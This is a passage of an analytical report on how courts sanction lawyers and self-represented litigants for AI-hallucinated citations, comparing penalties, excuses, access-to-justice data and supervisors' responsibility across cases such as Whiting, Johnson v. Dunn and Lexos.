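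Bush chose the amount because the misconduct covered three cases and smaller fines elsewhere had failed to stop similar misconduct. Other facts aggravated the misconduct. The lawyers had committed it while appealing sanctions for earlier misconduct, and both had been disciplined for lack of candour. Tennessee's highest court censured Egli in 2017, and a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. The lawyers also defied the order to explain and accused the judges of conspiring against them. The court could have held them in contempt too, but thought it had made its point.

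### *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*

A month earlier, the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states, had dealt with a similar brief very differently. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer representing herself, had sued Frontier Airlines for $15 million after it left her off an overbooked flight. Her appeal brief cited seven invented cases and attributed false quotations or propositions to two real ones, according to *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026).

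Amarsingh admitted that she had used ChatGPT and had checked none of this. She had taken a course on AI ethics by the time she responded. But she also blamed an algorithm that supposedly made AI tools "grab" the wrong cases. She blamed Frontier and the court's clerks too, claiming she never received the corrected Frontier brief that pointed out the fabrications. The judges noted that the brief had been available online for more than six months before they questioned her. In any case, they were not inclined to accept the excuse that other people should have caught her errors sooner.

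The Tenth Circuit also used Rule 38, but with a different standard of fault. The conduct, viewed objectively, must show "intentional or reckless disregard" of a lawyer's duties, but it need not be in bad faith. The court held that a complete failure to check was reckless. It ordered Amarsingh to pay Frontier $1,000 and sent the decision to Maryland's disciplinary authority. It thought dismissing her appeal as a sanction would be too harsh, and instead ruled against her on the merits.

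The judges counted her candour and remorse in her favour, along with the novelty of lawyers' use of AI when she filed the brief on 24 January 2025. Counting novelty was generous, because *Mata* had been decided 19 months earlier and the ABA had issued its guidance on generative AI the previous July.

### What the excuses were worth

The New Mexico Supreme Court was much less willing to excuse ignorance. In September 2026 it sanctioned Stephen Aarons, who was appealing a client's murder conviction in *State v. Sandoval*. Aarons had asked ChatGPT to summarise the trial. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that his brief included four witnesses who did not exist, one of them a police officer called Michelle Amarillo, and false testimony from three more people. The brief also misrepresented two real precedents. Some of the invented evidence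 hurt his own client, because a man named Danny Stanton supposedly testified that the defendant had threatened him. Searching a case-law database would not have exposed any of these witnesses, so Aarons needed to check the summary against the trial transcript, which he didn't do.

Aarons called it "an honest mistake" and said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate facts (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). At the hearing, he had told the justices that he "assumed" ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof" summary (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). One justice asked whether he watched the news. The court found that he lacked remorse and concern for his client, whom he had not told about the errors. It held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

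Amarsingh received some credit for ignorance over a brief from January 2025, while Aarons received none in 2026. The dates presumably matter, and so does the difference in stakes between a lost flight and a murder conviction.

Trusting the tool has been no better a defense for lawyers who used several tools. Feldman told Failla that he had run his brief through three rounds of AI review. Failla replied that even if this were true, Feldman would still have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read.

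Feldman also pleaded lack of time and money, saying he had given up his subscription to a research database because of the cost and had been too busy to visit a law library with free access. Failla answered that a lawyer who can't verify a citation shouldn't use it. Receiving a brief late may help a lawyer who accepts the blame anyway. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

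Illness and personal hardship are harder to assess. Amarsingh asked the Tenth Circuit to consider that the Army had recently discharged her on medical grounds after nearly 16 years. The judges noted the request but did not include it among their reasons for leniency. Poor health doesn't explain why a lawyer cited seven cases without opening any of them, though it might explain a missed deadline.

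Some lawyers argue that the false citation did no harm because they had described the law correctly. Pellegrin, a Louisiana lawyer, argued this in the federal Eastern District of Louisiana, and also pointed to his candour, his remorse and the small number of errors. The argument gives some support for a smaller penalty, because the court was less likely to reach a wrong result, but it fails as a complete defence. Judge Bush held in *Whiting* that real authority for a proposition does not cancel the harm of citing false authority for it, and somebody still has to search for the cited case.

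The excuse of filing the wrong draft can work at most once. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, quotes a ruling from *Coomer v. Lindell*, where the defence lawyers had blamed earlier AI errors on a one-off mix-up of drafts. When citation errors appeared again after the trial, the judge refused to overlook them.

### Whether concealment costs more than the error

Lawyers often conclude from *Mata* that covering up the mistake is worse than making it. Castel and Elrod both encouraged this view by suggesting that candour would have helped the lawyers before them. The penalties also seem to fit this view. Amarsingh admitted what she had done and paid $1,000, while Irion and Egli refused to answer and owed $15,000 each plus their opponents' fees.

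But these lawyers differed in more than candour. Irion and Egli had over two dozen errors, three appeals and disciplinary records, so we can't tell how much of the difference in penalty was for defying the court. The Connecticut lawyer was remorseful and still paid $3,500. Aarons admitted using ChatGPT, both in writing and at the hearing, and was fined $5,000, the same amount as the *Mata* lawyers after weeks of evasion. Candour also never fully protected a lawyer, since even Amarsingh was referred to the disciplinary authorities.

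In courts that require bad faith, concealment can also help prove that the lawyer is liable at all. Lying about a careless error gives the judge evidence of a guilty state of mind, which there would be little of if the lawyer had corrected the error at once. Many lawyers who correct their errors quickly will never appear in a sanctions opinion, so comparing published opinions probably understates how much candour helps.

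*Flycatcher* suggests that repetition can matter even more than concealment. Feldman's first brief, in June 2025, contained more than a dozen invented cases. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and offered him a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed to have told the court already. When Failla ordered him to explain, he sent a response that compared him to the scribes of ancient libraries and attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from a law firm's web page. Three weeks after Failla warned him to verify his cases, he filed another brief with another invented citation.

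Failla rejected most of Feldman's explanations as untrue or incoherent, but called his "continuous pattern of behavior" the most remarkable part of the misconduct and a significant reason for such a severe sanction. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* groups *Flycatcher* with *LeTennier*, another case in which a lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning. Courts seem to punish concealment more than an isolated error, but an admission does little to help a lawyer who then repeats the misconduct.

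### The range of penalties

The National Law Review describes a federal court weighing four aims when it chose a Rule 11 sanction: deterring abuse, punishing it, compensating its victims and keeping cases moving. These aims can call for different penalties. A fine paid to the court punishes the lawyer but doesn't compensate the opponent, who may have spent days looking for cases that don't exist. A fee award compensates the opponent but may be small if they spotted the problem quickly.

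*AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) describes one of the lighter penalties, in a Georgia case where a federal court publicly admonished a lawyer and let the opponents recover their fees, but imposed no fine. Removal from the case is much more serious, because the lawyer loses the work and the client has to find another lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute because three filings contained false citations.

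Some courts have tried setting a fine for each error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, a federal judge used a scale of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. Fifteen invented cases and eight false quotations came to $15,500. With the opponents' legal fees, the total later reached about $110,000. A scale like this is predictable and makes it harder for a judge to punish one lawyer more than another for the same errors. But an honest mistake draws the same fine as a lie, which is presumably why the judge in *Couvrette* also dismissed the claims.

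| Penalty | Case and date | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Medical Buyer's Group v. Pence*, Georgia, November 2025 | Public admonishment and opponents' fees, with no fine |
| Course | *Nora v. M & A Transport*, Louisiana, 2025 | Training on AI, $1,000 and a disciplinary referral |
| Fine | *State v. Sandoval*, New Mexico, September 2026 | $5,000, with contempt and a disciplinary referral |
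| Fee award | *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | All reasonable fees in three appeals, double costs and $15,000 from each lawyer |
| Removal | Insurance dispute, Massachusetts, 2026 | Lawyer barred from the case and up to $10,000 in costs |
| Bar referral | *Amarsingh*, Tenth Circuit, February 2026 | Referral to Maryland's disciplinary authority and $1,000 |
| Suspension | Zachariah Crabill, Colorado, November 2023 | A year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days |
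| Dismissal | *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, Florida, July 2025 | Four related suits dismissed, opponents' fees and a bar referral |
| Dismissal | *Couvrette*, Oregon, December 2025 | Claims dismissed, with fines and fees of about $110,000 |
| Default judgment | *Flycatcher*, New York, February 2026 | Judgment against the client, with fees to follow |

Crabill cited cases ChatGPT had invented and then blamed an intern. Colorado's lawyer discipline system, which can stop a lawyer from practising anywhere in the state, suspended him. A judge hearing a case often lacks that power. In the Sixth Circuit, only the chief judge can suspend a lawyer from practice before the court, so the *Whiting* panel could only refer the matter.

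Courts combine the penalties in the table rather than applying them one at a time in order of severity. Some of the smallest fines and some of the dismissals came with a bar referral. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge called such a referral the bare minimum.

### A fee award in figures

The fee award can be the largest part of a sanction. Courts usually calculate it as the hours an opponent's lawyers reasonably spent times a reasonable hourly rate, so they have to decide which hours count.

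An earlier order in the fireworks litigation gives a rough idea of scale. McDonough (2024), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, directed Whiting's lawyer to pay $19,739.80 in fees for one of the suits. That award concerned the groundless suit and had nothing to do with false citations. Assume, purely for illustration, that defending each of the three appeals cost the same amount, and that the lawyers charged $300 an hour. Each appeal would then have taken about 66 hours, and the sums would be:

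- fees for three appeals: 3 × $19,739.80 = $59,219.40
- fines: 2 × $15,000 = $30,000
- total before double costs: $89,219.40

On these assumptions, a total of around $100,000 is plausible, even though the fines are only $30,000. Irion and Egli are jointly liable for the fees, so the opponents could collect the full $59,219.40 from either of them.

Suppose that only 10 of the 66 hours in each appeal went on the false citations. If the court could award fees only for that work, the total would be 3 × 10 × $300 = $9,000, less than a sixth as much. Roughly this limit applies when a court uses its inherent power to compensate an opponent, because the Supreme Court held in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) that such an award may cover only the fees that the misconduct caused. Bush could go further because Rule 38 allows a court to award the full cost of a frivolous appeal, and the misconduct had made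 these appeals "almost entirely frivolous". The legal basis for an award can therefore change its size severalfold, even when the errors and hours are the same.

A fee award can be hard to collect. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge who had imposed case-ending sanctions ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. This appears to be the sequel to *Flycatcher*.

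### When the client pays

Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, lost more than he did, at least at first. It was defending a lawsuit over trademark infringement and the sale of allegedly stolen goods. Failla struck out its motion to dismiss and entered default judgment against it, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. The amount of damages will depend on what happens to the remaining defendants. The opinion does not describe Affable playing any part in the false citations.

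This looks unfair and seems hard to reconcile with Rule 11, which forbids a court to impose a monetary sanction on a represented client for its lawyer's false statements of law. A default judgment is not formally a monetary sanction, and Failla also relied on the court's inherent power, but Affable may well end up paying far more than any fine.

The traditional reply comes from *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court held that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. A client chooses the lawyer and benefits when the lawyer does well. If the client never bore the consequences, they would fall on the opponent, who didn't choose the lawyer. The client may also be able to sue the lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice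 claim.

A malpractice suit is a remedy, but not a very good one. Affable would have to pay a second lawyer, and would normally have to prove that it would have done better in the first case if Feldman had been competent. Feldman or his insurer would also need to have the money. A client with a weak defence would recover little, which is perhaps fair, but one with a good defence would have to try the original case again inside the malpractice suit.

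The reply from *Link* is more convincing for milder penalties. If a court strikes a false brief, the client loses an advantage it should never have had. Default is harsher, and courts in New York reserve it for extreme cases. Failla weighed five factors: intentional bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether anyone corrected the misconduct, and the likelihood of more. All five counted against Feldman. But they mostly concern the lawyer, and Failla didn't explain in the ruling why she couldn't have removed Feldman and given Affable a month to hire someone else. That would have stopped the false citations just as well. Default is therefore justified only if it deters other lawyers more strongly, or if the other parties had already lost too much time.

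Other courts have separated the two more carefully. Bush declined to sanction Whiting because the court had no evidence that he had taken part. The dismissals in *ByoPlanet* were without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could file their claims again. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach*, an essay on *Johnson v. Dunn* from an electronic-discovery organisation, argues for calibrated sanctions partly because they protect litigants. A client whom the court spares can still suffer. Bush wrote that the judges could no longer rely on anything in Irion's and Egli's briefs and now viewed their clients' cases "with skepticism".

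## People who represent themselves

Affable lost its case because of what its lawyer had filed. People who represent themselves sign their own filings, so a judge who sanctions them punishes the person responsible. But judges have fewer ways to punish them. Self-represented litigants have no licence to suspend and no firm to share the bill, and their reputation with judges matters less because they may never be in court again. They account for about 60% of the American matters in UNC Law Library's count, so the sanctions that lawyers fear most don't apply to the majority of the people who get caught.

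### The same duty, applied more gently

Rule 11's duty of reasonable inquiry also binds people without lawyers, but the committee that revised the rule in 1983 wrote in its notes that judges may consider their special circumstances. Federal judges must also read these people's filings charitably, a duty that Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, trace to the Supreme Court's decision in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). This duty lets a judge treat a muddled complaint as the claim its writer probably meant, but it doesn't extend to accepting an invented case as real.

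*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that New York's signing rule also binds every party, so even the people least able to check AI output are responsible for checking it. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* quotes a Brooklyn court's view that "a self-represented litigant acquires no greater rights than any other litigant". Judges do recognise the difficulty. Liu and colleagues cite rulings from Colorado and Washington State to support the point that people without lawyers lack commercial databases and often don't know that AI can make up a case.

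Charlotin's database gives a rough idea of what this means in practice. Its 50 decisions dated 19 to 29 May 2026 involve 30 self-represented people, six in Canada, and 20 lawyers, one in England. The table counts each decision once, under its most serious outcome.

| Most serious outcome | Self-represented (30) | Lawyers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 2 |
| Admonishment or reprimand | 4 | 2 |
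| Fine or costs | 3 ($100, C$100 and $1,000) | 1 ($2,000) |
| Filing struck in whole or part, or citation disregarded | 3 | 0 |
| Order to certify every future filing | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on filing without a lawyer | 1 | 0 |
| Referral to a professional regulator | 0 | 4 (one also had to pay $22,749, and one was removed from the case) |
| Order to show cause, or sanctions recommended | 0 | 6 |
| Judgment reversed | 0 | 1 |
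| Court decided against sanctions | 0 | 1 |
| No outcome listed | 8 | 3 |

Of the 22 self-represented people with a listed outcome, 14 got only a warning or an admonishment, compared with four of the 17 lawyers. Another six lawyers were still waiting for the court's decision. Courts made self-represented people and lawyers pay about equally often (three times in 30 and twice in 20), but the lawyers paid far more.

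The number of invented cases explains little of the difference in penalties. Brandy Dorsey, who represented herself in a Maryland appeal, cited six invented cases and received a warning. William Maxwell paid $1,000 in an Indiana federal court for one invented case and one false quotation. A lawyer in the same court paid $2,000 for two invented cases.

These figures cover 11 days, and the database includes only decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing. For 27 of the 30 self-represented people, the database lists AI use as implied. The table also doesn't show whether a lighter outcome reflects leniency or better behaviour, since some of the lawyers may have lied about their errors or repeated them.

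Courts have found some unusual ways to penalize people who have no law licence. Striking the false part of a brief, as the federal appeals court in Atlanta did in *Downing v. Brown*, seems the fairest, because the filer loses only what the false citation might have gained. A federal judge in Missouri ordered Syreeta McNeal to provide a certification with every future filing, a requirement similar to those some courts impose on everyone. In *Avery v. Beauzil*, a Florida appeal court barred one party from filing anything without a lawyer. That penalty is mild for people who can afford a lawyer, but it more or less keeps those who can't out of court. Warnings, by contrast, can be too lenient, as suggested by the entry for *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho*, in New Mexico, which reads "Warning (again)".

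### How much of what they file is AI-written

The false citations that courts report reflect only a small part of AI use. Shah and Levy ran a random sample of 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. For 2023 it flagged 1.0% of the sample, and for 2024 it flagged 3.5%. The share then tripled to 10.5% the following year and reached 18.0% in early 2026. Sampling error alone could put the true 2026 figure anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

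The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as one complaint in five. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, so the figure is not specific to self-represented people. Shah and Levy drew the sample from a public archive in which self-represented filers are under-represented. If those filers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among their complaints is higher than this figure.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only people without lawyers, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose (even sentence length, words that chatbots overuse, and varied vocabulary) instead of using a commercial detector. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so he subtracted their share. After that adjustment, the high-scoring share of freely drafted complaints from after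 ChatGPT's release was 13.9%, or between 10.3% and 15.4% with a stricter or looser cut-off. For complaints on a standard court form, it was 4.3%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on did not test the detector on legal text, and that detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection but doesn't settle the second, because few of those complaints may have come from unrepresented people writing in a second language. The response also warns that paraphrased AI text often escapes detection, which would make the 18% figure too low.

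*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a detector that flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on a set of controls and on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented cases made AI use almost certain. By that method, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI drafting. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* extends the finding to San Francisco and notes that it excludes debt-collection suits.

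AI-written filings don't necessarily contain false citations, and neither federal study checked whether the cited cases were real. About 635 of the 1,058 matters recorded by UNC Law Library, or 60%, involve self-represented people. Even if all of those were in federal court, they would equal less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 self-represented civil cases that Shah and Levy count there for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Many AI-written complaints presumably cite no invented cases, since a complaint mostly sets out facts. Courts must also be missing some invented citations, or correcting them without a published decision.

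### Access to justice, and who pays for it

The argument for leniency starts from the price of a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, put the choice into a simple model. Someone has a claim worth *v* if it succeeds. A lawyer costs *p* and wins with probability π_L. Going alone wins with the lower probability π_S and takes drafting effort worth *d*, of which AI saves a share *a*. Going alone is the best choice when

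(1 − a)d / π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (π_L − π_S)

People represent themselves when a claim is worth enough to justify the work but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 20% of the time and spends time worth $4,000 on drafting. Without AI, nobody in this example represents themselves, and claims under about $16,700 never reach a court. If AI halves the drafting, people with claims worth $10,000 to $20,000 represent themselves. Most of them, those with claims under about $16,700, would otherwise not have sued. The rest would have hired a lawyer, and now accept a 20% chance of winning instead of 60% because it is cheaper.

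The court statistics suggest that the newcomers are the larger group. Cohen-Sasson found that filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose 54.7% after ChatGPT's release, to 6,423 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell only 3.2%. Because other things also changed in those years, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Prisoners can't easily use AI, so it should make less difference to their petitions. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier upward trend. This is decent evidence that AI caused part of the increase.

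What the newcomers gain is less clear. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, the complaints that looked AI-written contained more legal citations than the others (a median of 6.0 per thousand words, against 4.4), but courts dismissed more of them (61.1% of completed cases, against 53.6%). People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, so this doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. Cohen-Sasson also argues that being heard is valuable in itself, and that more filings at a steady success rate mean more successes. Shah and Levy's figures partly support the second point. Outright wins stayed below 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days, but settlements in such cases rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900.

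Both studies are a poor test of the strongest case for access, that of a tenant or debtor who has been sued. Almost all of the federal increase came from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The new plaintiffs are also not especially poor, since the share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, though someone who can pay a $405 filing fee may still be unable to afford a lawyer. Most people without lawyers are in state courts, where Stanford University (2026) puts the share of civil cases with at least one unrepresented party at 75%.

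Much of the extra work falls on opponents and courts. eDiscovery Today's *More Pro Se Filings Because of AI Means Increased Defense Costs* (2026) relays a warning to insurers about longer pleadings and more filings to answer, and one insurer, Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI. Defence lawyers have an interest in making this claim, but court records partly support it. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, because there were nearly twice as many cases and each had 38% more entries. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also had 23% more entries each, so people without lawyers aren't responsible for all of the extra filings.

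In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) feared that problems in delivering justice might offset people's gains in access to it. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in federal court were ending about as quickly as before the pandemic, so the courts have kept up so far, at least on the simplest measure.

The access argument is a good reason for leniency after a first mistake, particularly by someone who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case. It is a weaker reason to excuse people from checking their citations altogether, because that work may then fall to an opponent who also has no lawyer.

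### Help instead of punishment

Checking that a case exists doesn't require a paid database. In the May 2026 sample, 23 of the 30 self-represented people and 14 of the 20 lawyers had cited at least one invented case. A free search on CourtListener would have raised doubts about most of these citations, and filers can leave out any case they can't find. Not having a subscription matters more for the next step, which is reading the decision and judging whether it supports the point. *From Process to Evidence* found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

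Many federal districts run self-help centres that explain procedure, and the federal courts publish standard complaint forms. Text on forms is flagged as AI-written less often, which looks encouraging, though Cohen-Sasson cautions that a form's fixed wording also makes AI text harder to detect. Liu and colleagues recommend guidance on AI for unrepresented filers, along with better public access to court decisions and automated citation checkers.

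The timing of a warning probably matters a good deal. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before. A lawyer may read about a colleague's fine and change how they work, but a first-time plaintiff is unlikely to have heard of it, and a judge's warning comes after the opponent has already searched for the fabricated citations. A notice on the filing page or a check at submission would come early enough to prevent that search.

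An automated check at the filing counter would carry its own risk, because the tools that Liu and colleagues tested also flagged real citations. A lawyer could dismiss those warnings after some reading, but someone without legal training might delete real precedents that helped their case.

Nobody has yet published results on whether any of this reduces false citations. Researchers at Stanford Law School have funding to test AI error checks, redesigned notices and referrals to legal help in real cases, focusing on high-volume ones such as eviction and debt collection.

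## Supervisors, co-counsel and law firms

People who represent themselves usually write, sign and file their own papers. In a law firm, one lawyer may draft a brief, another revise it and a third file it, with two more lawyers' names at the bottom. If one of them adds an invented case, the court has to decide which of the others share the blame, and whether the firm does too.

### How responsibility spreads

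Rule 11 holds the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the signer has a personal duty to inquire and can't delegate it to a colleague. The Court also concluded that judges could sanction only the signer, not the firm. A 1993 amendment added the current rule that firms share responsibility except in exceptional circumstances.

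Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision, can apply to lawyers who did not sign the filing. The ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI read them as requiring a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI use. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise meet their professional duties, and must make sure they are trained. Licensing authorities enforce these rules by looking at what the manager did to prevent violations in general, whereas a judge applying Rule 11 looks at what the signer did about one filing. A good AI policy can therefore help a manager accused of poor supervision, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the brief.

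### *Johnson v. Dunn*

The *Sanctions Order* in *Johnson v. Dunn* (US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) describes in detail how false citations got past several experienced lawyers. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. The state had hired Butler Snow, a large law firm, to defend Dunn. Artigliere's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) reports that the firm had earned more than $40 million from this client since 2020.

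In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. William Cranford drafted both and sent them to his supervisors, the partners Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two fairly uncontroversial points and added five citations without looking any of them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. Lunsford, who led the practice group, didn't read the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it within about 15 minutes.

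Johnson's lawyers spotted the false citations. Judge Anna Manasco ran her own searches, could not find the cases either, and ordered the Butler Snow lawyers to explain themselves at a hearing. Three hours later Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing because he had to be in court in Georgia the day after, but Manasco refused.

The lawyers described how their team worked at the hearing and in written statements. Lunsford said that whoever added a citation was supposed to have checked it, so he wouldn't have expected Cranford to check a partner's additions. Cranford confirmed that he didn't normally do so. The partners mostly took the passages they added from earlier briefs. Drafts went up the hierarchy for review, so nobody reviewed citations that a partner added at the end. This saves time when the earlier briefs are sound, but it doesn't catch fabricated citations if a partner uses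 a chatbot instead.

Manasco had trouble finding a rule that the lawyers had broken. Rule 11 hasn't covered motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, since 1993, and both motions were about discovery. Alabama's rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods, and two of the three lawyers hadn't known that AI was involved. The remaining option was the court's inherent power to impose sanctions, which requires bad faith. In Alabama's federal courts, simple recklessness doesn't meet that requirement.

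Manasco found that all three lawyers met this standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from the courts and from his own firm. Cranford had signed without even a spot check. Lunsford, the only one on the team whom the state had appointed as a deputy attorney general, had neither checked the motions nor asked anyone else to. For Cranford and Lunsford, this is a very broad reading of bad faith. Neither knew about the AI, and failing to check a colleague's work is normally negligence or, at worst, recklessness. She reasoned that the slightest effort would have exposed the problem, so making none showed indifference to whether the motions were true.

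She also thought fines were inadequate. Courts had mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000 in similar cases, and if those fines worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". This doesn't quite follow, because the number of cases can rise with the number of lawyers using AI even if each fine deters some of them. Her point about the client is more persuasive, because a small fine has little effect on a lawyer who keeps a large client. A lawyer from the Alabama attorney general's office had said at the hearing that Lunsford remained its counsel of choice.

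Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She gave them ten days to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She did not fine them. She decided against suspending them from practice in her district because Butler Snow had paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for further fabrications. Morgan Lewis's 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no further fabrications.

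Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow itself. In June 2023 the firm had warned all its lawyers that AI output could look perfectly researched and still be wrong. Lawyers needed written permission from a practice group leader to use AI for research, and they had to check the results fully by traditional methods. Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably and saw no evidence of bad faith.

If the motions hadn't concerned discovery, Rule 11 would have applied, and Butler Snow would have shared responsibility unless it could show exceptional circumstances. The firm seems to have expected this, since it accepted that the court could sanction it and asked only for a modest penalty. So its release was due partly to its policy and partly to luck, because the motions Reeves had edited happened to concern discovery.

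### Signing without checking

Rule 11 did apply in *Lexos v. Overstock*. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing the image of a computer cursor, and Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, who runs a small practice in Texas, wrote the response. He asked ChatGPT for helpful cases, and later told it to play a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request.

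The response contained a nonexistent case, invented quotations and real cases that didn't support the argument, according to the US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026). Seth cited one of the real cases, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, to support admitting testimony from an expert who had used the wrong definition of a patent term, but the appeal court in that case had upheld the exclusion of such evidence.

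Four other lawyers had signed the response, along with a second brief that repeated some of the errors. None of them had used AI or knew that Seth had. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11, which in her view doesn't require bad faith even when the judge raises the matter. She fined four of the five a total of $12,000, including $5,000 for Seth. She also revoked his permission to appear in the case and ordered him to report himself to his licensing authorities.

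Robinson relied partly on *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming injury case from a year earlier. Rudwin Ayala, of the national firm Morgan & Morgan, had uploaded a draft motion to the firm's own AI tool, MX2.law, and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (requests to keep certain evidence from the jury). Eight of the nine cases in the result didn't exist. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2025) blamed "our internal artificial intelligence platform".

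Ayala's supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and the local lawyer, Taly Goody, had relied on Ayala's experience and let their signatures go on the motion without seeing it. The US District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) rejects this as a defence, because a lawyer who makes no inquiry has not made a reasonable one. Judge Kelly Rankin added that reading the motion might have raised suspicions, since the invented cases had no page references and gave only a year where a full date belonged. LawNext's *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that Ayala lost his permission to appear and paid $3,000. The duty to check was the same even though a tool from one's own firm may well look safer than ChatGPT.

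The table covers only lawyers who had not used the AI tool themselves.

| Case | Lawyer | Part in the filing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* | Cranford, drafter | Signed and filed without checking a partner's citations | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
| *Johnson* | Lunsford, group leader | Skimmed one motion and didn't read the other | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
| *Johnson* | Daniel Chism and Lynette Potter | Names on one or both motions, but no part in them | Released |
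| *Lexos* | Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Didn't read the briefs | $3,000 and an order to set up checks at his firm |
| *Lexos* | Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer | Didn't read the briefs | $3,000 |
| *Lexos* | David Cooper, local counsel | Read the briefs but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| *Lexos* | Michael Doell, associate | Drafted other passages and made minor edits | Public admonishment only |
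| *Wadsworth* | Morgan, supervisor, and Goody, local counsel | Never saw the motion | $1,000 each |
| Delaware federal case, reported in November 2026 | Local counsel | Received the brief at the last minute | In breach, but no fine |

A lawyer from another state needs a court's permission to appear in a single case, and usually a local lawyer as a sponsor. In Kansas, only the local lawyer can file documents, and the court's rules require that lawyer to take a meaningful part in the case. Cooper got the briefs on the day they were due, noticed nothing odd, and trusted the Texas lawyers' citations. Robinson thought Cooper's role made checking especially important, because a local lawyer's name gives a filing a presumption of legitimacy.

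The Delaware magistrate judge in the case Law360 reported was more forgiving and didn't fine the local lawyer, who had also accepted responsibility. Cooper had gone further by voluntarily giving up sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year. His contrition still helped him, because Joe and Kula, who accepted no responsibility, each paid three times as much as he did.

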